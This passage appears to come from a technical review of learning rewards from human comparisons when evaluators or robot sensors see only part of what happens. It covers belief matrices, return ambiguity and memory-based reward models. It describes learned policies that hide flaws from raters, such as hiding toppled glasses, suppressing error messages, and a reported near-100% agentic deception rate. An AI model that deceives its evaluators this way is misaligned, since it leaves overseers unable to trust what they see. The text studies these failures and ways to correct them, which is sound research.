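The program needs the evaluator's beliefs in a form it can calculate with. Lang and colleagues use a table with one row for each recording and one column for each trajectory. Every entry is a probability $B(\tau \mid o)$, the evaluator's confidence that trajectory $\tau$ lies behind recording $o$, so each row adds up to 1. They call this table the *belief matrix*, $\mathbf{B}$. For the cupboard, with a suspicion of $q = 0.1$, it looks like this:

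| Recording | In view, door open | Placed well, door closed | Toppled, door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed door | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Multiplying a row by the true returns (4, 5 and −3) gives the evaluator's value for that recording, which is 4 for the open door and 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 for the closed one. Writing $(\mathbf{B}G)(o)$ for this value, the corrected choice probability is

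$$P(o_A \succ o_B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(o_A)-(\mathbf{B}G)(o_B)]\big)}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the evaluator picks the closed door in about 55 of 100 comparisons.

The only change to fitting is that the program averages its predicted returns using the rows of $\mathbf{B}$ before putting them into the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers, the return functions that minimize the loss are exactly those that reproduce all of the evaluator's choice probabilities. Unfortunately, there can be many such functions.

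### What the answers leave open

Some changes to the returns don't affect the evaluator's answers. In the cupboard example, suppose the return of a toppled glass rises by 9, from −3 to 6, and the return of a well-placed glass falls by 1, from 5 to 4. The evaluator gives the toppled glass a weight of 0.1 and the well-placed one a weight of 0.9, so the two changes cancel and the closed door is still worth 4.2. Returns of (5, −3) and (4, 6) therefore produce identical answers, however many questions the evaluator answers. But under (4, 6), the robot does best by toppling the glass and shutting the door.

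On a scale where the glass in view is worth 4, the answers establish a single equation,

$$0.9\,G(\text{placed well}) + 0.1\,G(\text{toppled}) = 4.2,$$

and every pair of returns that satisfies it fits equally well.

The program can sometimes rule out such a change on other grounds. A return is a sum of rewards, and a step that occurs in two trajectories contributes to both totals, so no reward function can produce some combinations of returns. The dangerous changes are the ones that the evaluator's averaging cancels *and* that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity in the return function, or return ambiguity for short:

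$$\ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $\Gamma$ maps a reward function to a return function. Its image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, is the set of return functions that reward functions can produce. The kernel, $\ker\mathbf{B}$, is the set of changes to the return function that $\mathbf{B}$ averages to zero for every recording. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the answers if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant and a member of the overlap between these two sets. If the overlap contains only zero, the answers determine the returns as completely as they would under full observation. In the cupboard example, the overlap contains more than zero because a reward function can score "standing behind the door" and "toppled behind the door" separately.

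The ordinary learner's estimate, 4.2 for both outcomes, also satisfies the equation, so knowing $\mathbf{B}$ doesn't rule it out. But with $\mathbf{B}$, the program can detect that the evaluator's answers aren't enough to determine whether toppling is bad. If it still picks a fit arbitrarily, it can do worse than a program that doesn't use $\mathbf{B}$ at all. With (4, 6) the robot topples glasses on purpose, while with (4.2, 4.2) it merely has no reason to avoid toppling them. Lang and colleagues construct a similar example, in which some returns that fit the answers lead to worse policies than ordinary learning does.

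Better evidence resolves the problem more reliably than better algebra. A camera inside the cupboard adds two rows to the matrix, each with a single 1, one for a glass the evaluator sees standing and one for a glass the evaluator sees on its side. The evaluator can then compare the two directly. If the returns are (5, −3), the evaluator almost always picks the standing glass. If they are (4, 6), the evaluator picks it only 12% of the time. A program that started with even odds between these pairs would be 89% sure of (5, −3) after one answer in favour of the standing glass, and nearly 99% sure after two. To rule out every other pair of returns, it would have to repeat the comparison until the share of answers revealed the difference of 8, which together with the equation above leaves only 5 and −3.

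A blurry camera is less of a problem than a closed door. Suppose the camera inside the cupboard has fogged up and shows the correct outcome 80% of the time, and the evaluator knows this and considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. The evaluator then values an image of a standing glass at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 and an image of a toppled one at 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4. These are two equations in the two unknown rewards, and their only solution is 5 and −3. Lang and colleagues prove that the rewards can be recovered in this way whenever the noise is mathematically reversible and the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule without ruling out any trajectory. The program doesn't have to know which noisy image the evaluator saw. The result doesn't cover a closed door, which isn't reversible because both outcomes produce the same image.

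### A test with simulated evaluators

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on their two software-installation tasks. In the task with error messages that the agent can suppress, it installs CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, or stops early. In the task with the long logs, it installs NumPy, a library for numerical work, or skips the installation. They compared ordinary learning with a learner that had the evaluator's exact belief matrix:

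| Setting | Ordinary learning | With the belief matrix | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, evaluator's suspicion of a hidden error 0.5 | Installs, hiding errors | Installs, hiding errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Installs openly | Stops early | Stops early |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, evaluator's trust in a silent log 0.9 | Skips it | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
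| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Ordinary learning missed the best policy in all four settings, and its expected return was between 0.5 and 3.5 below the best policy's. The corrected learner found the best policy in three of them.

Return ambiguity explains the failure. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The answers therefore determine only an average value for success with and without suppression, and the fitted reward can overvalue success with suppression. The other CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, yet the learner found the best policy there, and Lang and colleagues write that "we consider this to be luck". The fitting procedure happened to produce a harmless candidate among many that fit equally well. Random variation between runs doesn't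 explain this, since all ten training runs ended with the same policy.

The theory predicted the two NumPy successes. A silent log can mean a quiet success or a skipped installation, but every step of the skipped installation also occurs in trajectories that the evaluator can identify from their logs. Those trajectories determine the value of skipping, so the rest of the silent log's value must belong to the quiet success. The theory also predicted the experiment's one failure, but not its third success.

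The conditions were also as favourable as possible. The learner received exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories instead of a finite sample of answers, and the researchers specified the evaluator's beliefs themselves. The experiment confirms that the algebra works in a tiny world, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the correction would work with people, whose beliefs somebody would have to estimate.

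### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Estimated beliefs will contain errors, and for this Lang and colleagues prove a robustness theorem. If the return ambiguity is zero, a program whose belief matrix is slightly off will infer returns that are only slightly off. The bound is simplest when the matrix is square and invertible. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\big|J_{\tilde G}(\pi) - J_G(\pi)\big| \le 2\,\rho\,\|\mathbf{B}\|\,\|G\|\,\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|^2,$$

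where $\tilde G$ is the inferred return function, $\rho$ is the size of the error in the matrix, and $\rho$ is at most half of $1/\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|$. The double bars measure size, which for a matrix means the most it can stretch a vector. In the general case a polynomial of degree five replaces the factors that involve $\mathbf{B}$.

The important quantity is $\|\mathbf{B}^{-1}\|$, which is large when a substantial change in the returns hardly affects what the evaluator thinks of any recording. Suppose the fogged camera is right 80% of the time and the program assumes 79%. It then infers returns of 5.14 and −3.14 instead of 5 and −3, which is close enough for practical purposes. If thicker fog makes the camera right only 55% of the time and the program assumes 54%, the same error of one percentage point gives 6 and −4. The theorem guarantees errors below about 0.8 in the first case and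 about 28 in the second, so it is of little use when the camera is this unreliable.

The theorem guarantees nothing for the closed cupboard, because that case doesn't meet its condition. It also covers only mistakes about beliefs. There will be further errors if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, or if the program has too few answers to estimate their valuations.

### Beliefs about features

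A complete belief matrix is infeasible for any real robot. Even a toy robot with 100 states and 20 steps could have up to $10^{40}$ trajectories, each with its own column. Lang and Forré instead base their theory on the features they think people judge by.

Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, $G(\tau) = w \cdot \varphi(\tau)$, where $\varphi(\tau)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. After watching recording $o$, the evaluator expects the features to have values $e(o)$, and so values the recording at $w \cdot e(o)$. The belief matrix can then be replaced by a few numbers per recording, one for each feature.

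The cupboard's returns fit this form. Putting a glass away is worth 4, placing it out of the way at the back adds 1, and toppling it subtracts 8, which gives returns of 4, 5 and −3 as before. An evaluator with $q = 0.1$ who sees the closed door believes that the glass is at the back and that it toppled with probability 0.1, so the expected return is 4 + 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 4.2.

Comparisons of the open and closed doors alone still can't separate the value of the back from the cost of toppling. But if the robot also topples some glasses at the front, in plain view, comparing those runs with successful ones establishes the cost of toppling. If that cost is 8, the closed door's value of 4.2 implies that the back is worth 1, and the program can then assign −3 to a glass that toppled unseen. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity of this sort, meaning that any change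 in the weights that leaves the value of every recording unchanged also leaves the return of every trajectory unchanged.

The most attractive property of the approach is that the program can learn to penalise a flaw even in recordings where the evaluator neither saw nor suspected it. At $q = 0$ the closed door is worth 5, and a program that models the evaluator as having no suspicion infers the same value for the back and still gives the hidden toppled glass −3.

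The correction also fixes both errors that ordinary learning made in this cupboard. The program adds 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 to the trusting evaluator's 4.6 and 8 × 0.25 = 2 to the suspicious evaluator's 3, so a well-placed glass scores 5 with either evaluator. The clumsy robot then learns to leave the glass in view instead of hiding a toppled one, and the skilful robot learns to use the back of the cupboard.

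This approach depends heavily on the assumption that toppling carries the same penalty everywhere. If a toppled glass at the back is worse, say because it rolls out when someone opens the door, then the visible cases give the wrong penalty and no number of closed-door comparisons will correct it. The penalty is also hard to estimate. With a difference of 8, an evaluator picks the toppled glass about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a few dozen answers establish that toppling is bad but not how bad. For the suspicious evaluator, if the program estimates the penalty at 4, it adds back only 1 and rates the back of the cupboard no better than the front.

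The program's own records must also show which glasses toppled. Correcting for the evaluator's view doesn't help if the robot's sensors missed the event too.

### Covering an unknown set of features

The designer won't know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A program's belief model *covers* the evaluator's true model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, a single set of weights in the program's model reproduces both the true return of every trajectory and the evaluator's value for every recording. They prove that a program infers the correct returns if its model is complete and covers the true one.

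Because the model covers the true one, some setting of its weights matches both the evaluator's valuations and the true returns. Fitting the model to the evaluator's answers may find a different setting with the same valuations. But completeness means that settings with the same valuations have the same returns, so the program still finds the true returns.

Suppose the program has separate features for glasses that fall to the left and glasses that fall to the right, while the evaluator cares only whether a glass fell. The program's model covers the evaluator's because it can give both features a weight of −8. It doesn't matter how the program divides the evaluator's suspicion of 0.1 between left and right. A program with no feature for toppling can't cover this evaluator.

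Adding features makes covering easier but completeness harder to achieve. Once the program has separate weights for left and right, it needs visible examples of both. If every glass that fell in plain view fell to the left, the weight for falling to the right remains unknown, and a robot could learn to topple glasses to the right. Each extra feature needs its own evidence, or an assumption that links it to the others, so a designer can't solve the problem by including every imaginable feature.

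Lang and Forré propose taking the feature list from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. These networks already represent many aspects of a scene, so their features might include what a typical evaluator cares about. The program would need to describe, in those features, both what the robot did and what a person would believe after watching the recording. The proposal's assumptions are untested, and Lang and Forré ask for experiments. The description of the person's belief looks like the weak point. If the network detects the shadow of a fallen glass under the door but most people would miss it, that description has to leave it out. Completeness is also a serious worry, because a foundation model has a huge number of features.

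### What one would have to measure in people

A program can't infer the evaluator's beliefs from comparisons alone. An evaluator who values the back of the cupboard at 1 and suspects a toppled glass one time in ten would show the 55% preference for the closed door. So would one who values the back at 3.4 and suspects a toppled glass four times in ten. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), who showed more generally that a program can't learn both someone's values and how they make choices without further assumptions.

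So the designer has to measure beliefs separately, most obviously by asking. After some of the comparisons, the interface could ask, "How likely is it that the glass fell over?" That takes a few seconds, but people may state one probability and act on another. Suppose a cautious evaluator says 0.1 but acts as if the risk were 0.3. The closed door is then worth 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 to them. A program that assumes the evaluator acted on the stated 0.1 infers that they dislike having glasses at the back, and the robot leaves them all at the front. The designer could detect this mismatch by telling some evaluators the true share of toppled glasses and checking whether their answers match it.

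Beliefs also differ between people and change over time. In the experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, a video of a crash shifted people's answers, which suggests that a few recordings can alter what evaluators expect of a robot. A belief matrix measured in the first week of training may be wrong by the third, particularly if someone has since opened the cupboard.

A designer could set the evaluator's belief instead of measuring it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* trained people to judge in the way that the learning program assumed. Similarly, a designer could inspect a sample of closed cupboards before each session and tell evaluators how many contained a toppled glass. Nobody seems to have tried this, and some people would surely stick to their own impressions.

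A cruder approach models how reliable an answer is without modelling what the evaluator believed. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for annotators' knowledge and judgement. In its simplest form, this would mean using a smaller $\beta$ when the view is blocked, so that those answers count for less. This should help when people guess at random, but it can't reverse a consistent mistake. If most evaluators prefer the closed door because they trust it, a smaller $\beta$ doesn't change which option the model infers they prefer.

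Evaluators can also be wrong about what will happen after the recording, an error that a belief matrix over past events doesn't cover. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this *misprediction* in people who use AI systems, and distinguishes it from the partial observability that Lang and colleagues study. In the kitchen, an evaluator may know exactly how the glasses stand in the cupboard but not foresee that the next person to reach in will knock them over.

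The closest thing to a later empirical test is *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which studies language-model agents whose raters see only part of what they do. Training for task success drove the rate of deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks, which included web shopping and question answering with search. A method called e-PoG, which treats the evaluation as a game with incomplete information, brought the rate close to zero. On the shopping and search tasks, it also achieved the most successes without using forbidden tools. These results are much stronger evidence than the installation examples that the problem is real and that training can reduce it. However, the study did not involve robots or test whether a fitted belief matrix recovers what people want. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured people's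 beliefs about the hidden part of a robot's behaviour and used them to correct the reward.

Such an experiment would take fairly little work, because it needs no policy training. Evaluators would compare recordings taken from outside the cupboard and report how likely they think a toppled glass is. The researchers would fit one reward with the reported beliefs and one without. A second group, who can see inside the cupboard, would then compare the same attempts. For evaluators with $q = 0.25$, the ordinary reward predicts that the second group will prefer a well-placed glass at the back to one at the front 27% of the time, while the corrected reward predicts 73%. A hundred answers would be more than enough to tell which prediction is closer.

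## Fitting the reward when the robot's sensors miss part of the state

The program fits the reward using the robot's sensor log, so correcting for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs can't make up for gaps in that log. These gaps cause state aliasing, in which different situations produce the same latest reading.

### One reading, two histories

Suppose a gripper closes on a glass behind a box, where the camera can't see it. A touch sensor reads "held" with probability 0.9 if the gripper has the glass and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before any readings, the two cases are equally likely. The robot takes two readings, then either lifts or stops. Lifting earns +1 if the gripper has the glass and −1 if it doesn't, and stopping earns 0.

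Each "held" reading multiplies the odds that the gripper has the glass by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each "not held" reading multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The order of the readings doesn't matter yet, because nothing changes between them.

| First reading | Latest reading | Belief that the gripper has the glass | Expected reward for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Not held | Held | 0.36 | −0.28 |
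| Held | Not held | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Not held | Not held | 0.02 | −0.97 |

The latest reading is "held" in both of the first two rows, but the robot should lift in one case and stop in the other. A reward based only on the latest reading assigns lifting the same score in both cases. That score is the average over the two histories, 0.64, so the robot lifts in both. In 100 attempts it makes 10 failed lifts, while a robot that used both readings would make 2.

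How much return the robot loses by forgetting depends on the penalty for a failed lift. With these rewards, the average return falls only from 0.385 to 0.35, because the forgetful robot also completes a few more lifts. If a failed lift broke the glass and carried a penalty of 5, the average score for lifting after "held" would be slightly negative. The forgetful robot would then never lift, and would miss out on a return of about 0.3 per attempt.

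Comparing whole trajectories makes this problem harder to notice. The program can assign one score to each "held" reading and another to each "not held" reading, then add them up. Trajectories with two, one and zero "held" readings out of two then get evenly spaced totals. The true gaps are 1.19 and 0.69, so the program fits a gap of about 0.94 to both. At $\beta = 1$, it predicts preferences of 0.72 where the true ones are 0.77 and 0.67. A designer checking these predictions would find little wrong. But the robot decides at the last step, where the score for lifting is the same after both histories.

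### Scoring only the latest observation

Many programs still compute the reward from only the current observation and action. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to chop down trees in the video game Minecraft. They describe the task as partially observed, yet their reward model takes only the current image and action as input. The method still performed competitively with the alternatives they tried, including one that received the game's own reward. That is plausible for this task, since the value of the next blow depends mostly on whether a trunk is in front of the agent, which is visible in the image.

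*VLM-AR3L* (2026) also starts from a POMDP and then scores single images. Its comparisons come from a vision-language model, and such models are still less reliable when reasoning about several images or a video, so judging one frame at a time gives more reliable comparisons. One frame is enough if the hidden fact has a visible effect, such as a glass coming into view once the arm has lifted it clear of the box.

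Sometimes the designer can add the missing fact to the log. In the grip example, a counter of "not held" readings would remove the aliasing without changing the network. This only works for facts the designer thought of.

### Giving the reward a memory

A more general remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the robot has recorded so far. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, did this with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers $h_t$:

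$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

The program learns the memory rule $\delta$ and the reward $R$ together. Early and colleagues fitted them to labels of each trajectory's return, but the same network can also compute the returns for the Bradley–Terry formula.

Each of the five simulated tasks hid one relevant fact. In one, an agent earned reward in a treasure zone only if it had picked up a key first, but the log contained only its current position. The average squared error in predicted return was 7.8 for a memoryless model and between 0.4 and 0.5 for three recurrent ones. In the hardest task, a spacecraft had to land, wait on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Only one of the recurrent designs reliably taught agents to hover. In that design, the layer that computes the reward receives the current state alongside the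 memory, so the memory doesn't also have to store the current state.

A script produced the labels instead of people, so the researchers also tested how the models coped with wrong labels. On nearly every measure, they had to swap the labels of at least 30% of the trajectories before the best recurrent model did as badly as the memoryless one with correct labels. They also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers was enough for every task, which nobody would know for a task in a kitchen.

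Early and colleagues gave the policy access to the reward model's memory as well. Agents trained on the true reward without memory did poorly. The gripper's policy also needs memory, since a robot that doesn't store its first reading can't lift selectively, however good its reward is.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied memory to comparisons made by people. Their network gives a segment $\sigma$ of $H$ steps the score

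$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\; \hat r(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t).$$

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes the reward $\hat r$ from the steps up to $t$. Another layer uses the entire segment to set the weights $w_t$, which add up to 1. A fall or a turn towards the goal can therefore get more weight than the uneventful steps around it.

They compared this network with a memoryless one and with an LSTM whose rewards all had equal weight. Each group below averages four datasets, with eight training runs per dataset:

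| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm lifting and moving objects | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The numbers are success rates for the arm tasks and normalised scores for the rest. The transformer did much better in the mazes, but the differences on the arm tasks were small. The LSTM also had memory but barely beat the memoryless network in the mazes, so memory alone doesn't explain the transformer's lead. The weights may explain it, or the transformer may be easier to train.

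It's also unclear how well these results apply to robots with missing sensors. The networks received the simulator's record of the robot's state, which is far more complete than a camera image. The memory mostly supplied context that the researchers had used when judging the trajectories, such as which way the robot had been heading. They gave all the answers themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. There is clearer evidence for memory from a one-legged robot that learned, from 300 comparisons, to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward has to depend on the number of rotations, and a robot trained with a memoryless reward never learned to do the double backflip.

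When training the policy, Kim and colleagues use each step's reward without its weight. The steps that decided the evaluator's answer then get no extra weight, so the policy maximises a different total from the one fitted to the answers. The reward model's memory is also limited to a fixed number of recent steps. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them, uses the same kind of sliding window. If the "not held" reading came before the window starts, the model again can't tell the aliased states apart.

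Later evidence is less favourable to transformers. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested both types of reward model on similar walking tasks and on tasks with a simulated hand, using comparisons from crowdsourced workers. The memoryless network performed more consistently, and the researchers chose it for their method. A memory is worth adding when the designer can name something the log leaves out, but when the log already contains nearly everything, it mostly gives the network more ways to fit noise.

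### When the hidden state is in the evaluator

The LSTM's memory can represent a fact about the world, such as the key, or a fact about the person judging. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies the second case. The program sees the full state of the environment $s_t$, but the evaluator has an internal state $u_t$, such as impatience or confidence, which changes as they watch. The reward for action $a_t$ is $r(s_t, u_t, a_t)$. Someone who sees the arm clip a glass in the first few seconds may judge the rest of the attempt harshly, even if it is flawless.

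Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy without memory can fail badly with such an evaluator. Their example is abstract, but it fits a robot at a front door. The robot should knock at every step until the door has opened once, and then stay quiet. The door starts closed, and at each later step it is open or closed with equal probability. A policy that remembers whether the door has opened always succeeds. But suppose a policy sees only the door's current state and the step number. If the door is closed at the third step, it may have been closed all along, or it may have opened at the second step and closed again. These histories are equally likely and require opposite actions. Since the door is closed at the third step in half of all attempts, the policy acts wrongly at that step in a quarter of all attempts.

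With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, treating the whole history as the state would mean handling about $10^{32}$ histories. Kausik and colleagues avoid most of this work because the next visible state still depends only on the current state and action. The program can therefore learn how the world responds in the ordinary way and needs the history only for the reward.

How often the evaluator gives feedback also affects how many attempts learning takes. Kausik and colleagues use the example of a combination lock that clicks when every digit so far is correct. With six digits and ten options each, someone who hears every click needs at most 60 tries, while someone who learns only at the end whether the lock opened may need a million. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with the number of digits. Judging only complete attempts has the same drawback when success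 depends on a long chain of correct steps. They recommend history-dependent methods for such tasks, with one network shared across all time steps, so that what the program learns about one digit carries over to the next.

Comparisons create another problem if the robot learns while people use it. A program that treats a strong preference as success does best by showing a good attempt next to a terrible one, so people never stop seeing terrible attempts. Kausik and colleagues propose choosing both attempts from policies that could still be the best, and picking the pair whose result is most uncertain.

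Their main results assume that the evaluator's internal state is a fixed function of what the evaluator has watched, in which case a network with memory can in principle reconstruct that state from the log. The assumption fails if, for example, the evaluator was already irritated before watching, and the network can't reconstruct that irritation from the log.

It is also unclear whether the robot's reward should depend on the internal state at all. The person who saw the glass get clipped may really want extra care from then on, or their harsh judgement may be a bias they would disown if someone pointed it out. Both produce the same answers, so a reward with memory fits either equally well. If it's a bias, a designer would want to fit the internal state and then leave it out of the reward, as Marklund and Van Roy's method does with mistaken expectations about the end of a segment.

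### Scoring beliefs instead of readings

A network with memory has to learn from expensive human answers what a "not held" reading implies. Ten readings can occur in 1,024 different sequences, but only one number matters for lifting, the probability that the gripper has the glass. Zolnouri and Cayci have the program calculate that probability first and then fit a reward to it. Their main example is users of conversational systems, but the same mathematics applies to a gripper.

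The program needs a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for how the hidden state changes and an observation model $\Phi(o \mid s)$ for the sensor. It updates its belief after each action and reading:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Phi(o_{t+1}\mid s')\,\sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{\bar s}\Phi(o_{t+1}\mid \bar s)\,\sum_{s} P(\bar s\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}.$$

The inner sum predicts the new hidden state, the sensor term reweights that prediction, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

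Suppose the glass now has a 10% chance of slipping out between readings, and once out it stays out. After a first reading of "not held", the belief that the gripper has the glass is 0.11. The possible slip lowers it to 0.10, and a "held" reading then raises it to 0.33. If the readings come in the opposite order, the belief is 0.82 after "held", drops to 0.74 with the possible slip, and ends at 0.26 after "not held". Order now matters because the later reading is more up to date, and a program that adds up one score per reading can't represent the effect of order.

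The full algorithm has two stages. For both trajectories in every pair, the program starts from a known initial belief and applies the update at each step of the log. At each step it also averages a list of reward features over the belief,

$$\phi_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\phi_r(s,a).$$

The gripper needs only one feature, which is +1 if it has the glass and −1 if it doesn't. The program adds up the average feature values along each trajectory and subtracts one total from the other. The second stage finds the feature weights $\mu$ that make the evaluators' answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, subject to a limit on the size of $\mu$.

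The first stage takes time proportional to the length of the trajectory and the square of the number of hidden states. This is fast enough for a gripper but far too slow for a whole kitchen, where a designer could instead use an approximate filter or a recurrent network that turns histories into beliefs. The analysis below still applies if someone can establish how accurate those beliefs are on average.

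### Three sources of error

The program has to learn its model of the world from data, so its beliefs will be slightly wrong. Suppose its model gives the sensor a 0.85 probability of reading "held" when the gripper has the glass, instead of the correct 0.9. If the glass doesn't slip between readings, the program's belief that the glass is held is nearly unchanged after two "held" readings, at 0.948 instead of 0.953. After "not held" and then "held", it is 0.44 instead of 0.36. The averaged features for these two histories are then 1.01 apart instead of 1.19. If evaluators compare lifts after these histories, the program will fit a feature weight of 1.18 to their answers, although the true weight is 1. Asking more people will make the program more confident in 1.18 without correcting the error.

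Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound that separates this kind of error from the ordinary shortage of answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they summarise it as

$$\text{error in } \mu \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho\,\sqrt N}}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{T B_r}{\sqrt\zeta}\,\epsilon_b}_{\text{model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{r_\mu\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

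Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $T$ the number of steps per trajectory, $B_r$ the largest possible size of the feature list, $r_\mu$ the limit on the weights, and $\epsilon_b$ the average error in the beliefs. The bound on the error in $\mu$ is tighter along directions in which the compared trajectories differed a lot.

The sampling term shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. The model-error term instead grows very slightly with more comparisons, because the proof requires good beliefs for every trajectory in a larger collection.

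The regularisation term is needed because the comparisons may not reveal every weight. For example, if every attempt in the data is equally gentle, the answers contain no information about how much gentleness matters. To handle this, the proof adds a small constant $\zeta$ to the measured variation in every direction. A larger $\zeta$ reduces the model-error term but raises the regularisation term. Zolnouri and Cayci choose $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to $\epsilon_b$, so both terms shrink with $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, and halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate.

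The robot can reduce the model error by learning a better model from ordinary logs, without human answers. Zolnouri and Cayci use a form of expectation–maximisation, which estimates the hidden states under the current model, adjusts the model to fit those estimates and repeats. Their guarantee for this step requires the starting model to be close to the true one.

Long trajectories make the bound much weaker because its sampling term is divided by $\rho$, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest return difference that the settings allow. Where the curve is flat, the answers are almost certain, and a small change in the reward has almost no effect on them. With $B_r = 0.1$ and $r_\mu = 1$, the returns of ten-step trajectories can differ by at most 2, which gives a slope of about 0.1. For 100-step trajectories, they can differ by 20, and the slope falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.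 Keeping the sampling term equally small would then require more than $10^{15}$ times as many comparisons. The full version of the model-error term is also divided by $\rho$.

Real comparisons would rarely be that lopsided, so this reflects the worst case the proof has to cover more than what is likely in practice. But the theorem still gives no useful guarantee for long trajectories unless the rewards per step are tiny.

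### When the guarantee applies

Belief errors can build up, since each update starts from the previous belief. Zolnouri and Cayci control this with two measures of overlap. For $\kappa_P$, take any two hidden states, apply the same action to both, and see how much the probabilities of the next state have in common. The smallest overlap over all such choices is $\kappa_P$. The other measure, $\kappa_\Phi$, is the smallest overlap between the sensor's readings in any two states. Both are 1 when the starting state makes no difference and 0 when the possibilities are completely separate. The guarantee requires

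$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

Each step's model error then adds to the belief error, but the total never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error added in one step. With $\kappa_P = 0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the multiplier is 2.

An overlap of 0.8 means that each state depends only weakly on the one before it. Objects in a kitchen don't behave like that, since a glass on a shelf is nearly always still there a moment later. With near-deterministic motion, say $\kappa_P = 0.1$, and the same sensor, $\alpha$ is 2.25 and the guarantee no longer holds.

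The slipping glass has exactly this $\kappa_P$. The sensor's overlap is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so $\alpha$ is 2.79. If the glass can't slip, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 3.1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even this simple gripper.

Oddly, a worse sensor makes the condition easier to meet. At $\kappa_P = 0.1$, it holds only if the readings overlap by more than 96%, which makes the sensor nearly useless. This happens because the theorem compares the program's belief with the correct belief, not with the true state. A useless sensor never changes either belief, so the program can't go wrong by misreading it, even though the robot still can't tell whether it is holding the glass.

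The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too conservative when motion is nearly deterministic. In the example with the misjudged sensor, $\alpha$ was far above 1, but the beliefs were off by at most 0.08 for those two histories. A designer whose robot fails the condition can still use the algorithm, but has to check the beliefs against known outcomes, for instance by moving the box and looking at the gripper.

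### Whose belief the answers follow

The bound also assumes that each evaluator's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the correct beliefs given the robot's log. In effect, it assumes that evaluators know only what the sensors recorded and reason perfectly about it.

A person who can see the glass doesn't fit this description. Suppose they compare lifting with stopping, which is worth 0, after the sensor readings "not held" and "held". They prefer lifting 73% of the time when the gripper has the glass and 27% when it doesn't, which averages to 44%. The formula predicts 43% from the belief alone, so the assumption causes little error when the rewards are this small. If lifting earns +8 or −8 instead, the person almost always prefers lifting when the gripper has the glass and stopping when it doesn't. They then prefer lifting 36% of the time overall, while the formula predicts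 10%. From the 36%, the program would infer that lifting is worth −0.6, when its true expected reward is −2.2.

The analysis also compares the correct and approximate beliefs on the same recorded history. It doesn't cover what happens when a new policy acts on the learned reward and reaches situations absent from the logs.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately in randomly generated worlds. The first experiment covered only belief tracking, in worlds with 20 hidden states, 20 possible observations and 10 actions. They ran the correct model and a slightly altered one on the same histories of 25 steps. The gap between the two models' beliefs rose from zero and then levelled off. Larger alterations and larger values of $\alpha$ produced larger gaps, as the theorem predicts. But they kept only worlds whose $\alpha$ fell within chosen ranges, so the experiment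 doesn't show how common such worlds are.

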